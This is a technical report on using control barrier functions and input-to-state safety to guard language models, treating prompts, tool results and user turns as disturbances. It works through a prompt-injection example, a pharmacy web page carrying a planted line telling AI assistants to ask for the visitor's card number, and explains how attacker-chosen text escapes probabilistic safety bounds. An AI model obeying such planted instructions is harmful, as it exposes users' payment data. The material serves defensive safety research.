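# Prompts, tool outputs and user turns as disturbances in barrier analysis of language models

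## Safe sets, disturbances and the ways text enters a language model

Barrier functions are a tool from control theory for proving that a system that starts in a safe state stays safe. Engineers have applied the method to drones, robot arms, walking robots and road vehicles. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to apply it to large language models, mostly hoping to guarantee that a model never produces toxic or harmful text.

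Unlike a robot arm, a language model keeps receiving text from outsiders while it runs. A user sends another message, or a search tool returns a web page that may contain instructions planted by an attacker. Control theorists call such outside influences disturbances. They have theorems that allow for disturbances if someone can bound their size in advance, but it is far from obvious that anyone can do this for text.

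### A truck that keeps its distance

*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to a heavy truck that follows another vehicle. The state, written x, is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. For the truck, these are the distance to the vehicle ahead, the truck's speed and that vehicle's speed. A formula gives the gap the truck should keep at those two speeds, which is about 21.5 metres when both vehicles travel at 16 metres per second (58 km/h).

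The barrier function h is the actual gap minus the required gap. The simulations start with the truck 27.4 metres behind the leader, where h is about 5.9 metres. The safe set consists of all states where h is at least 0, and the value of h is the margin by which the truck is inside the set. A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it, so proving safety means proving that the safe set is forward invariant.

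The proof rests on one condition on how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant, 0.1 per second for the truck. The truck's margin may shrink by at most 0.59 metres per second when it is 5.9 metres, by at most 0.1 when it is 1 metre, and not at all when it is 0. The condition implies that h multiplied by e^(αt) never decreases, so h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), and the margin can shrink towards zero but not below it. If the truck starts with a margin of 5.9 metres, it still has at least about 2.2 metres after ten seconds.

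This form of the condition comes from *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016), which allows any increasing function of h that vanishes at 0 in place of αh. Some earlier work required that h never decrease anywhere in the safe set. That also gives invariance, but it would forbid a car 200 metres behind another from closing the gap at all. Ames and colleagues had adaptive cruise control in mind, where the driver often wants to go faster than the car in front.

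The system described so far has no control input. Let u be that input, here the acceleration that the controller commands. Since u affects dh/dt, the condition becomes a limit on u, and h is a control barrier function if in every state at least one u meets the limit. An engineer can then put a filter after an ordinary cruise controller. The filter passes through any command that meets the condition and replaces any other with the nearest command that does.

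On the real truck the filter failed. In repeated runs with a hard-braking leader, h dropped below zero, because the truck's engine and brakes lagged behind the commands. Alan and colleagues describe the discrepancy as a disturbance d that adds to the control:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)(u + d)

The term f(x) is what the system does if left alone, and g(x) is how strongly inputs affect it. The disturbance bound δ is an assumed upper limit on the size of d. Given δ, a robust version of the theorem guarantees that the state stays in a somewhat enlarged safe set. The letters x, h, u, d and δ keep these meanings below, and u always refers to what the safety mechanism chooses, not to what somebody else types.

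Text arrives in separate pieces, so most of the work on language models needs the condition in discrete time, where the state moves in steps:

h(next x) ≥ (1 − a) · h(present x), with 0 < a ≤ 1

The constant a is the largest share of the margin that one step may use up. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a paper on robot motion, uses the condition in this form, and smaller values of a keep the robot further from the boundary. If the truck's computer checked the margin once a second, α = 0.1 would correspond to a value of about 0.095 for a. Applying the inequality t times shows that h is at least (1 − a)^t times its starting value, so h again never becomes negative.

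In continuous time, a trajectory can leave the safe set only by crossing its boundary, so controlling what happens there is enough, a result that goes back to Mitio Nagumo. Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions*, point out that a condition on the boundary alone does not give invariance in discrete time. The system can move from well inside the set to outside it in a single step. The inequality therefore has to hold at every step from every safe state, including the steps at which somebody else supplies the input.

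### One context for all text

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model takes the sequence of tokens so far, called the context, and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again. During each run, the model computes a vector of numbers for each token in the context, called its hidden state, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. An operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each vector. The last token's vector after the final layer determines the probabilities for the next token.

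In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) modeled this process as a control system whose state is the entire token sequence. At each step, the outside input is either a token, which the system appends to the sequence, or nothing, in which case the model generates the next token. They say the same definition extends to chatbots and to models that retrieve documents or use software tools.

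User messages, retrieved documents and tool results all enter a language model as tokens added to its input sequence, along with any text an attacker has hidden in them. Chat software places marker tokens around a user's turn or a tool's output, but these markers are part of the same sequence, and only training makes a model treat the text between them differently. This makes prompt injection possible, in which instructions in a document redirect the model from its user's task.

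Bhargava and colleagues also list ways in which such a system departs from the ones engineers are used to. The state grows with every token. And the outside input and the model take turns: each new token comes from one or the other. In the truck, u and d act at the same moment, so harder braking can offset a disturbance while it lasts. While software appends a 2,000-token web page, the model writes nothing, and a filter that works on the model's own tokens has nothing to work on. The page amounts to a jump, a sudden change of state. Either the margin beforehand was large enough to absorb the jump, or the state leaves the safe set and the filter has to bring it back. (A filter could also screen the page before it goes in. The screening is then part of the control, and whatever gets through is still a disturbance.)

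### Clocks and roles

Papers on this subject define time in three different ways. In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025), time runs through the layers of one pass of the model. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation via Barrier Lyapunov Control* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does the same, stating that "depth is treated as time". In *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026), each generated token is one time step. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) starts with tokens, then renumbers time so that each step is a dialogue turn, made up of one contribution from the bot and one from the user.

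Incoming text can have four roles in such a model of the system, and much depends on which one it gets.

Text can be the initial condition, the point from which the trajectory starts. The theorem then covers every text that puts the start inside the safe set, but does not cover text that comes later. Singh and colleagues treat the prompt this way. Their guarantee requires the prompt's starting margin to exceed a prescribed minimum, and it also places a condition on how h is changing at the start.

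Some papers treat text as a control input. *When control meets large language models*, a survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), describes prompt writing as a form of control in which a sequence of tokens "initializes and shapes" what follows. Bhargava and colleagues likewise use the letter u for the prompt, and Soatto and colleagues cast the human user as the controller. This makes sense for studying what a skilled user can get a model to do, but it is awkward for a safety proof, because the person who picks the input may be the attacker. This report therefore treats a user's message as a disturbance, d, where those papers would write u.

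The third role is disturbance, which is text that arrives during the run and that the safety mechanism did not choose. This is the role that requires a bound δ. A paper can include a disturbance and a bound without treating text as the disturbance. In Singh and colleagues' analysis, for example, the disturbance is an error in the control signal, much like the lag in the truck's brakes, and does not come from a user or document.

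Last, text can change the dynamics, the rule that determines how the state moves. Tran and colleagues take as their state the hidden state of the newest token at some layer. Where that vector goes next depends on everything earlier in the context, so the same vector can move differently after different documents. The survey by Nosrati and colleagues describes a more literal case in Mamba, a family of models that replaces attention with equations from control engineering. A Mamba model uses the incoming tokens to compute the matrices that update its state. A safety proof for one rule does not automatically hold for another, so the proof has to cover every rule that text could produce.

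The modeller partly decides which role a text gets. Bhargava and colleagues call the interleaving of starting text and control text "largely a design decision". Alan and colleagues make a similar decision for a truck following a lead vehicle. They count the truck's own brake lag as a disturbance, but not the lead vehicle's braking, because the truck receives that vehicle's acceleration by radio and they assume limits on it.

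A short example shows how far timing settles the question. A user asks an assistant when the local pharmacy closes, and the model writes a call to a web search tool. The tool returns the pharmacy's page, which lists the opening hours but also contains a line, planted by a stranger, telling AI assistants to ask for the visitor's card number. The model then writes its answer.

On the layer-depth clock, the question, the search call and the page are all in the context before the pass that produces the first word of the answer begins. Silvestre and colleagues treat the entire context as the initial state of the pass, so the page is part of the initial condition. Only the control signal enters between the first layer and the last, and in their design it acts on the first token. Once the model has produced a token, a new pass starts from a new initial state. The page also affects h, because the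 toxicity score from which Silvestre and colleagues build h rates the new token together with the context.

When time is measured in tokens, the user's question is the initial condition, since it is there before the model writes anything. After the model writes its search call, the page arrives as a disturbance, a jump of a few hundred tokens that the model did not generate.

When each time step is one turn, the user's question is the outside input, and the retrieved page arrives between two steps. Soatto and colleagues include the bot and the user in their equations, but no tool. They leave out retrieval, though they remark that it would be easy to incorporate. If the tool is not modelled separately, the page alters the rule that leads from one turn to the next, which is a change in the dynamics. A modeller could instead treat the tool as a third speaker with its own turn, which would make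 the page a disturbance again.

| Clock | One tick | The user's question | The pharmacy's page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer depth | one layer of one pass | initial condition | initial condition |
| Token | one more token in the context | initial condition | disturbance |
| Dialogue turn | one exchange between user and bot | disturbance | change of the dynamics |

The planted line is equally dangerous on all three clocks. But on the layer-depth clock, no text disturbs the system, because all the text is in place when the clock starts. A claim that a method is robust to disturbances therefore means little for prompt injection unless the reader knows which clock the method uses and what it counts as d.

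### When a bound is usable

A disturbance bound δ is usable only if it meets three conditions. The texts that actually arrive, including attackers' texts, must stay within it (coverage). It must be small enough for the resulting guarantee to exclude harm (non-vacuity). Someone must also be able to verify or enforce it while the system is running (checkability).

The truck's disturbance bound, δ, is fairly well supported. Alan and colleagues compared commanded and actual acceleration, found a largest difference of around 4 metres per second squared, and set δ at 4.5. That covers the braking manoeuvre they recorded. It may not cover worn brakes, but a truck can log both accelerations on every trip, so an operator would find out if the difference exceeded δ.

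Non-vacuity was the harder test. With one setting of the controller, the theorem guaranteed only that h would stay above −202.5 metres. The required gap at 16 metres per second is 21.5 metres, so this guarantee would still hold if the truck were 181 metres past the vehicle it was supposed to follow. Alan and colleagues call such guarantees "nearly meaningless". A better setting raised the bound to −4.4 metres, which guarantees a gap of at least 17 metres at the same speed. It still does not rule out a collision at a standstill, where the required gap is only 2 metres. In the test runs with this setting, h never went below zero, which is better than the theorem guaranteed.

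Few limits on text pass all three tests, though it is easy to pass some of them. A line of code can enforce a rule that no document may exceed 100,000 tokens, and the rule then covers every document that gets through. But a document of that length can contain almost any instruction, so a guarantee that allows for all such documents will rule out very little. A rule that incoming text may differ from a trusted original by at most three words is much tighter, but attackers have no reason to follow it. A limit on how far any text can move the model's hidden state would be closest to what the theorems require, but someone would have to establish it for texts that nobody has written yet. All three tests apply to every case below.

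## Input-to-state safety: what a disturbance bound buys

The robust theorem behind the truck's guarantee only limits how far outside the safe set the state can get when a disturbance can't be kept out but its size never exceeds δ. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) showed that a relaxed version of the safe set stays invariant under disturbances. (Tabuada later co-wrote two of the papers on language models.) Romdlony and Jayawardhana introduced the term input-to-state safety, defining it using a set of states to avoid. The version in general use comes from *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018), which restated the definition in terms of h.

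### The enlarged safe set

A controller that is safe without disturbances can fail completely under a modest one. Kolathaya and Ames give an example with a single number x that should stay at or below 2:

dx/dt = −x + x²u, with h = 2 − x

If the controller does nothing (u = 0), x shrinks towards zero and the system is safe. Now let x start at 2 and add a constant disturbance d = 1 to u. The equation becomes dx/dt = x² − x, and x goes to infinity in about 0.7 time units. No enlarged safe set would contain the state, so a bound on d does not guarantee safety unless someone also changes the controller.

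The trouble comes from the factor x². Write s for the amount by which dh/dt changes per unit of input, which here is −x². A disturbance of size δ can lower dh/dt by as much as |s|δ, and that has no upper limit as x grows. Kolathaya and Ames therefore add s itself to the controller's command. This raises dh/dt by s², and the correction and the worst disturbance together contribute

s² − |s|δ = (|s| − δ/2)² − δ²/4 ≥ −δ²/4

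The loss is now at most δ²/4 in every state, however large s becomes.

The theorem needs only some such limit on the loss. Call it ι(δ), where ι is an increasing function that is 0 at 0, and suppose that for every disturbance of size at most δ

dh/dt ≥ −αh − ι(δ)

Let γ(δ) = ι(δ)/α. The enlarged safe set consists of all states where h + γ(δ) is at least 0. On its boundary, h = −γ(δ), so the term −αh equals +ι(δ) and cancels the loss, which makes dh/dt at least 0. A continuous trajectory can leave the set only through this boundary, so the set is forward invariant. When δ = 0, the enlarged set is the original one.

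In the example α is 1, so x never exceeds 2 + δ²/4, or 2.25 for a disturbance of 1. This bound is loose because its derivation uses the least favourable value of s, which need not occur near the boundary. At x = 2 the corrected controller moves x inward at a rate of 18, while the disturbance pushes it outward at 4 times its own size. So x cannot pass 2 unless the disturbance exceeds 4.5, but at 4.5 the formula gives a limit of about 7.

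The theorem takes δ as given, and its proof doesn't help find it. Alan and colleagues call finding δ an important step of the control design in their 2022 tutorial, and for the truck they could find it by measurement.

### Tightening near the boundary

If the enlarged set is too large, an engineer can strengthen the correction by adding s/ε instead of s, where ε is a small positive number. The loss becomes at most εδ²/4, and the worst value of h rises to −εδ²/(4α). For the truck, with α = 0.1 and δ = 4.5, this worst value is about 50.6 metres below zero for each unit of ε. A constant ε of 4 therefore guarantees only that h stays at or above −202.5 metres, which is useless.

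Making ε small everywhere can make a controller overly conservative, as Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021) showed with a detailed truck simulation in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*. When the vehicle ahead braked from 15 metres per second to a stop, the truck left the safe set with ε at 2.5 but stayed inside it with ε at 1.5. At the lower value, however, the truck also left a large gap while cruising at constant speed, which on a real road would invite other vehicles to cut in.

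Their remedy is to let ε depend on h. They use ε₀e^(λh), which is small near the boundary and outside it, where the correction has to be strong, and large well inside the safe set, where the correction can fade away. The proof goes through as long as ε never decreases when h increases. The worst value h* then appears on both sides of an equation,

h* = −ε(h*)δ²/(4α)

and a computer solves it numerically. In the 2022 tutorial the same authors try this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor at its base keeps upright, with h equal to 1 at the upright rest position. A constant ε of 0.15 and an exponential one with ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 12 both give h* = −0.1. The guarantee is the same, but the exponential version lets the pendulum come closer to the edge of the safe set before it intervenes.

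The 2021 paper also points out that if the enlarged set is unacceptable, a designer can start from a smaller safe set whose enlargement fits inside the original one. The system is then safe in the original sense, but it has to avoid some states that were acceptable.

The guarantee assumes that the controller can apply as much force as the formula requires. In the 2021 simulation, ε₀ was e^(−5) and λ was 0.5. If the truck were exactly on the boundary of the safe set, with both vehicles at 15 metres per second, the correction term would require an extra 230 metres per second squared of braking, while the paper's limit for the truck is 6. The simulated truck stayed inside the safe set, where the correction is smaller, at about 4 metres per second squared for a margin of 8 metres. If a disturbance moved the truck to the boundary instantly, the brakes would be far too weak, which matters for language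 models because text arrives all at once.

### How the disturbance gets in

In the systems so far, the disturbance adds to the control. Both act on h through the same factor s, so wherever the control has no influence on h, the disturbance has none either. Engineers call such disturbances matched. The assumption is common. *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control* (Almubarak, Sadegh and Theodorou, 2023) uses a quite different method, but its robustness analysis also has a bounded disturbance enter through the control channel.

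Krstic (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters*, gives the two their own channels:

dx/dt = f(x) + g₁(x)d + g₂(x)u

He then proves that h can serve as a control barrier function for such a system exactly when, in every state where u has no influence on dh/dt, the system's own motion is enough to make up for the disturbance. In the pendulum example, the motor's torque has no immediate effect on h at certain combinations of angle and speed. A gust that acts as an extra torque has no immediate effect there either, but a slip in the joint that shifts the angle directly would lower h when the motor cannot counteract it.

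Incoming text is about as unmatched as a disturbance can be, because the filter has nothing to act on while software appends a page. Krstic's condition must then hold without any contribution from u, which amounts to requiring that the page itself be harmless enough.

Krstic also objects to the name "input-to-state safety", because the property concerns a disturbance and "input" in control theory usually means what the controller chooses. He writes that the same confusion had already arisen in robust control over "input-to-state stability", the older notion on which Romdlony and Jayawardhana modelled theirs, and he proposes "disturbance-to-state safety" instead. The case for his term is even stronger with language models, where "input" normally means the prompt. Alan et al. and Almubarak et al. nevertheless kept "input-to-state safety".

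His definition differs in substance too:

h at time t ≥ β(h at the start, t) − ρ(largest |d| up to time t)

The function β is what remains of the starting margin, which fades with time, and ρ converts the size of the disturbance into a depth below zero. The guarantee depends only on disturbances that have already arrived and weakens as larger ones come in, so nobody has to choose a δ in advance. This only postpones the problem of bounding text, because an operator who wants to know beforehand whether the system can do harm still needs an upper limit to put into ρ.

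### A score between −1 and 1

Barrier functions for language models often come from a classifier, a second model that rates text. Suppose its score is h, running from −1 for clearly harmful to 1 for clearly harmless, and suppose that δ already measures the effect of the disturbance on the score, so that

dh/dt ≥ −αh − δ

Adding the constant δ/α to h turns this into the undisturbed condition from the truck, with h + δ/α in the place of h. Hence

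h(t) ≥ −δ/α + (h(0) + δ/α)e^(−αt)

and a trajectory that starts in the safe set never falls below −δ/α. With α = 2 and δ = 0.5 the floor is −0.25. If the score starts at its maximum of 1, it is certain to stay positive for about 0.8 time units, and after that the guarantee permits slightly negative values.

Whether −0.25 is acceptable depends on what kind of text the classifier gives that score, which the theorem can't determine. At δ = 2 the floor reaches −1, the lowest score any text can have, so the guarantee holds for every system, safe or not. Kolathaya and Ames include this limit in their definition by requiring that γ(δ) not exceed b if h cannot fall below −b. They also remark that a version covering arbitrarily large disturbances would be less interesting, since it would allow states far into the unsafe zone.

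A larger α raises the floor. With α = 10 and δ = 0.5 it is −0.05. But a larger α also requires a controller that, whenever h is negative, pushes it back up at a rate of at least α|h| minus the disturbance. For a language model, that means there must always be some next token, or some adjustment of the hidden state, that raises the score quickly enough. Someone has to show that this holds for the model in question, because putting a larger α in the formula doesn't make it true.

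### Text as jumps

The differential inequality describes a disturbance that leans on the system continuously, whereas text comes in jumps. Keep the discrete-time condition at ordinary steps, and let a document or message lower h by up to J at the steps where one arrives:

h(next) ≥ (1 − a)h(present) − J

With a = 0.2 and a jump at every step, the worst value of h settles where h = 0.8h − J, so h = −5J. If a jump comes every N steps, the filter has time to move h back toward zero between jumps, and the worst value is −J/(1 − 0.8^N). The last column uses J = 0.3.

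| Steps from one jump to the next | Worst value of h | With J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5J | −1.5 |
| 2 | −2.78J | −0.83 |
| 5 | −1.49J | −0.45 |
| 10 | −1.12J | −0.34 |
| 50 | −J | −0.30 |

On the classifier's scale, a lower bound of −1.5 rules out no texts, while a bound of −0.34 rules out the worst texts but not mildly bad ones. Starting with a high score helps little, because the score can decay from 1 to 0.11 in ten steps without breaking the condition. The first jump can then take it to −0.19, the second to −0.32 and later ones to −0.34.

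Spacing the jumps further apart raises the worst value towards −J but never above it. Faster recovery has the same limit. With a = 1, the filter restores safety in a single step, and the worst value is still −J however often the jumps come. To stay at or above zero, the system needs a margin before the text arrives, which it gets by starting from a smaller safe set. If the filter treats h = 0.34 as the edge instead of h = 0, jumps of 0.3 every ten steps never take the true score below zero. If a jump came at every step, the edge would have to be at 1.5, which is higher than any text scores.

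How often jumps occur depends on what counts as a step. If each token is a step, an assistant normally writes dozens or hundreds of tokens between one message or tool result and the next, so the bottom row of the table applies. In that case, the frequency of jumps hardly matters and the result depends almost entirely on J. If each dialogue turn is a step, the user speaks at every step and the top row applies, though the constant a would then describe recovery over a whole turn and might be much larger than 0.2.

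A score between −1 and 1 can never fall by more than 2, so J = 2 is a correct but useless bound for all text. A tighter bound has to be derived from the model or from restrictions on the text.

### Systems that jump

Control theorists have long studied impulsive and hybrid systems. The state of an impulsive system moves continuously except at certain instants, when it jumps. A hybrid system mixes continuous motion and jumps more generally. Most of the theory offers two kinds of guarantee, one of which suits text much better than the other.

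The stricter kind limits each jump. Bieker, Kussaba and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Construction of Barrier Functions for Switched Impulsive Systems*, combine earlier results into one theorem. Between jumps, h has to satisfy the usual condition on its rate of change. At a jump, for every state in the safe set,

h(after) ≥ θ · h(before), for some θ ≥ 0

so a jump from a safe state has to land in a safe state. *Safety Control of Impulsive Systems with Control Barrier Functions and Adaptive Gains* (2025) likewise imposes a separate condition on the state immediately after each jump, because a derivative cannot describe an instantaneous change. The frequency of the jumps plays no part here. Bieker and colleagues ask for a minimum gap between them, but only to rule out infinitely many jumps in a finite time.

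Their theorem also covers systems that switch between several rules of motion, if the condition on the rate of change holds under every rule. That fits the case where a document alters a model's dynamics. But the theorem assumes a finite list of rules and a known function that gives the result of each jump. For text, this function would have to describe the effect of any page a stranger might write. *Forward Invariance of Sets for Hybrid Dynamical Systems (Part II)* (2020) has a related requirement for hybrid systems generally, that invariance hold uniformly over all the disturbances considered, and describes this as key to certifying safety in real applications.

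The other kind of guarantee limits how often jumps occur. Hespanha, Liberzon and Teel, in *On Input-to-State Stability of Impulsive Systems*, consider systems that settle down between jumps but get knocked away from rest by each one. They show that such a system remains stable if the jumps are not too frequent on average. The usual way to write this, which also appears in *Uniform Input-to-State Stability for Switched and Time-Varying Impulsive Systems* (2019), is

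number of jumps in a period of length T ≤ N₀ + T/τ

where τ is the average spacing and N₀ allows for an occasional burst. An assistant that may read three documents in quick succession, and otherwise one for every 100 tokens it writes, would have N₀ = 3 and τ = 100.

Dashkovskiy and Mironchenko (2012), in *Input-to-state stability of nonlinear impulsive systems*, relate the size of jumps to how often they can occur. If V, a measure of distance from rest, decays at rate c between jumps and each jump multiplies it by at most m, the system is stable whenever the gaps between jumps exceed (ln m)/c by some fixed amount. With a decay rate of 2 and jumps that double V, gaps somewhat longer than 0.35 time units are enough. Even jumps that multiply V by 100 are allowed if they are rare enough.

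This kind of limit is attractive for text because software can enforce it. A few lines of code can hold back a new document until the model has written a given number of tokens, no matter who wrote the document or why. The limit would easily meet the tests of coverage and checkability.

Spacing out the jumps does not, however, replace a limit on the size of the input. The multiplier m limits growth in proportion to the distance the state has already travelled. The outside input can also add to the state directly at a jump, and Dashkovskiy and Mironchenko's final estimate has a separate term for this, which grows with the largest input and which no spacing removes. J likewise remains in the bottom row of the table. Splitting a long page into short pieces, with the model writing in between, would reduce J only if the harm were spread evenly through the page, but a one-line instruction fits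 into a single piece.

These frequency results also concern stability, which allows an excursion after every jump as long as it dies away. That is a reasonable standard for a vibrating machine, but the assistant in the pharmacy example may cause harm by asking for the visitor's card number just once, even if it then returns to discussing opening hours.

### Noise without a bound

Some disturbances have no upper limit. The usual model of random noise follows a normal distribution at each moment, so the noise eventually exceeds any δ. An absolute guarantee of safety is then impossible for most systems, and stochastic barrier results instead give a probability of staying safe over a limited period.

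The standard argument is short. Let r be a risk score that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. Suppose that from any state, averaged over the noise, r rises by at most c per step. Then

probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps ≤ r(start) + cT

The bound follows from adding to r an allowance of c for each remaining step. The sum never rises on average, because each step removes c from the allowance and adds, on average, at most c to r. A non-negative quantity that never rises on average reaches 1 with a probability no greater than its starting value, which is r(start) + cT for a run of T steps. With r(start) = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the chance of trouble in 500 steps is at most 6 per cent. At 9,900 steps the bound reaches 100 per cent and guarantees nothing, which is why such results are stated for a finite number of steps.

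Krstic designs safety filters for random noise by placing the barrier condition on the average rate of change of h. He leaves it to other techniques to derive a probability from that condition. Noise usually makes the filter more cautious. In one of his examples, the safe set is x ≤ 0 and the noise is stronger the further x lies below 1. The filter has to start acting at about x = −0.65, whereas without noise it would not need to act while x is negative.

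He assumes that the noise has a known strength. When the strength is unknown and changes over time, he writes, the strength itself must be treated as an ordinary disturbance, and safety degrades in proportion to it. The probabilistic method therefore depends on knowing the distribution of the disturbances.

An attacker chooses messages instead of drawing them from a distribution. Suppose that one message in ten thousand raises r by 1 and the others leave it unchanged. The average rise is 0.0001, as in the calculation above, and the 6 per cent holds for ordinary users. But an attacker who has found the bad message sends it first, and the system is unsafe after one step. The attacker can also read the model's replies before choosing the next message, which the proof does not allow for. Even plentiful data on past users would not fix this, because the attacker may send a message that no ordinary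 user ever would.

The method suits the random sampling of each token the model writes much better. A user can influence the token probabilities but not the draw itself. A proof could average over these draws and take the worst case over the incoming texts. The constant c would then be the largest average rise in risk that any permitted text can cause in one step, and the proof would need an upper bound on it.

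## A disturbance budget for an idealised transformer

Two papers prove barrier theorems for a mathematical model of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The later paper also works out how large a disturbance its safety filter can tolerate, a number that engineers using the general theorems must find themselves. However, that disturbance is an error in the filter's own signal, whereas prompts, web pages and tool results enter the model elsewhere.

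### Steering one token through the layers

In the model of Silvestre and colleagues, the state consists of the vectors of all tokens in the context, which change from layer to layer. A transformer rescales every vector to a standard length after each layer. In the model, this keeps each vector on the surface of an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, so the state stays bounded. Attention moves a vector along the surface in a direction that depends on the other vectors, while the feedforward network moves it in a direction that depends only on its own position.

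The paper adds one artificial token in front of the prompt and replaces its ordinary motion with the control input u. Developers already put fixed text in front of prompts to steer models away from toxic output, but here the added token keeps moving while the pass runs. (Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, place their filter after the pass instead, where it acts on the predicted token.)

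Safety depends on the vector of the last token in the context. A classifier uses this vector to rate the toxicity of the sentence that the next token would produce, and h is a toxicity threshold minus that score.

Because u acts on the first token and h depends on the last, a push takes effect with a delay. It moves the first token, which alters the attention term for the last token, which only then alters dh/dt. A truck would have the same delay if h measured nothing but distance, since braking changes the speed first and the distance later. The usual remedy is a second-order barrier, which uses an auxiliary quantity

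q = dh/dt + αh

The ordinary barrier condition holds as long as q is at least 0. The control appears in dq/dt, so the filter imposes a second condition of the same kind on it, dq/dt ≥ −α₁q. Both h and q must be at least 0 when the pass begins.

Silvestre and colleagues prove that for almost every choice of attention weights, some u always meets this condition. They assume only that the toxicity score has a non-zero slope wherever the state is on or beyond the edge of the safe set. They leave the controller's design to later work and report no experiments.

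### How much the first token can do

In the proof, the first token's effect on the last within each attention head (one of several attention operations that run side by side) is proportional to the attention the last token gives to the first. If attention were spread evenly over two tokens, the first would get half of it. Over 2,000 tokens it would get a two-thousandth, and the filter's intervention would have to be about a thousand times as large to have the same effect. A trained model does not spread its attention evenly, so the real factor could be much smaller. Still, a long document can weaken the filter even if its content is harmless.

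Some theory supports steering the first token. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, report that in simplified models where each token attends only to earlier ones, the first token determines where all the others end up, because all tokens eventually converge. When they fed the output of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, back into its first layer, every token decoded to the word "The" after four rounds. So the first token has full control only at a depth where the model no longer produces usable text.

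Real models are much shallower than that, with 6 to about 100 layers according to Farid's *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026). Rodríguez Abella and colleagues explain that a stack of layers can approximate a differential equation to any desired accuracy, given enough layers that each make a small enough change, but nothing ensures that a given trained model is close to this limit. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) avoids the approximation by treating each layer as one discrete step. It follows only the last token's vector and holds the rest of the context fixed, so each prompt gets its own linear model. Layer depth still serves as time, but the prompt helps set the dynamics.

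The phrase "almost every choice of attention weights" is also weaker than it sounds. Singh and colleagues point out that the theorem applies to one state at a time, and that the exceptional weights can differ from state to state. Suppose the filter failed only when p − y = 0, where p is a weight and y describes the state. For any given y, only one value of p fails, but every p fails at the state where y = p. Using the filter on a particular trained model therefore requires verifying the condition throughout the region that the trajectory may visit.

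### A margin that has to be kept

A filter of the kind described so far keeps h from becoming negative, but it allows h to sit at 0.001 for the whole pass. Singh and colleagues keep the model and the steerable first token and demand more. In their version h has to stay above a minimum margin ε, and when it drops below a higher level, the target clearance h_c, the filter has to bring it back up. (This ε has nothing to do with the tuning parameter in the truck's controller.)

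For this they use a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty V that grows without limit as h approaches ε. The logarithmic form is

V(h) = ln(h/(h − ε))

With ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.41 at h = 0.3, 0.69 at h = 0.2 and 2.4 at h = 0.11. As long as V stays finite, h cannot reach ε. The filter makes V decay towards its value at the target clearance:

dV/dt ≤ −β(V(h) − V(h_c))

It cannot make V decay to zero, because h would then have to grow without limit, and h can never exceed the toxicity threshold. Dividing by the slope of V turns the requirement into a minimum rate of change for h:

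dh/dt ≥ w(h), where w(h) = β(V(h) − V(h_c)) · h(h − ε)/ε

The required rate w is positive between ε and h_c, zero at h_c and negative above it. In the simulations ε is 0.1, h_c is 0.3 and β is 2. At h = 0.2 the margin must then grow by at least 0.115 per unit of depth, while at h = 0.4 it may shrink by up to 0.28. A trajectory that meets the requirement throughout satisfies

h(t) ≥ min(h(0), h_c)

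so if it starts at 0.4 it never falls below 0.3, and if it starts at 0.2 it never falls below 0.2.

Since u cannot change dh/dt immediately, the filter works on the surplus σ = dh/dt − w(h), the amount by which h is doing better than required. Among all inputs it picks the one closest to the nominal input for which

dσ/dt ≥ −μ(σ)

where μ is an increasing function with μ(0) = 0. A surplus that starts at 0 or above then stays there.

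### What the filter can tolerate

Now let an error d of size at most δ add to u. Write L for the largest effect that an error of size 1 can have on dσ/dt anywhere in the region considered. The condition weakens to

dσ/dt ≥ −μ(σ) − Lδ

Singh and colleagues offer two ways to deal with this. The first tightens the constraint by adding Lδ to the right-hand side of the filter's condition. The extra term cancels the worst error, so the floor on h remains min(h(0), h_c). This works for any δ if the designer knows δ and L and the controller can apply as large an input as the formula requires.

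The other is to leave the filter alone and accept a lower floor. With μ(s) = s, the choice in the simulations, the surplus can sink to −Lδ, so h is only certain to change at a rate of at least w(h) − Lδ. If w(h) exceeds Lδ somewhere between ε and h_c, then h cannot fall through that level. The largest value of w in this range, written w̄, therefore sets the limit:

δ* = −μ(−w̄)/L

For the values above, w peaks at about 0.117, near h = 0.186, so the budget is δ* ≈ 0.117/L. The guaranteed floor, for a trajectory that starts at or above it, falls as follows.

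| Largest error, as a share of δ* | Guaranteed floor on h |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.27 |
| 75% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 0.19 |
| more than 100% | none above ε |

As long as disturbances stay within the budget, the state remains inside the safe set with some margin. This is a stronger result than ordinary input-to-state safety, under which a disturbance may take the state slightly outside the set.

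The designer can also enlarge the budget. Doubling β doubles w̄ and so doubles δ*, and choosing μ(s) = 10s multiplies δ* by ten. As with the truck's brakes, a larger budget requires more force. The theorem puts no limit on u, and Singh and colleagues claim no guarantee when u is limited.

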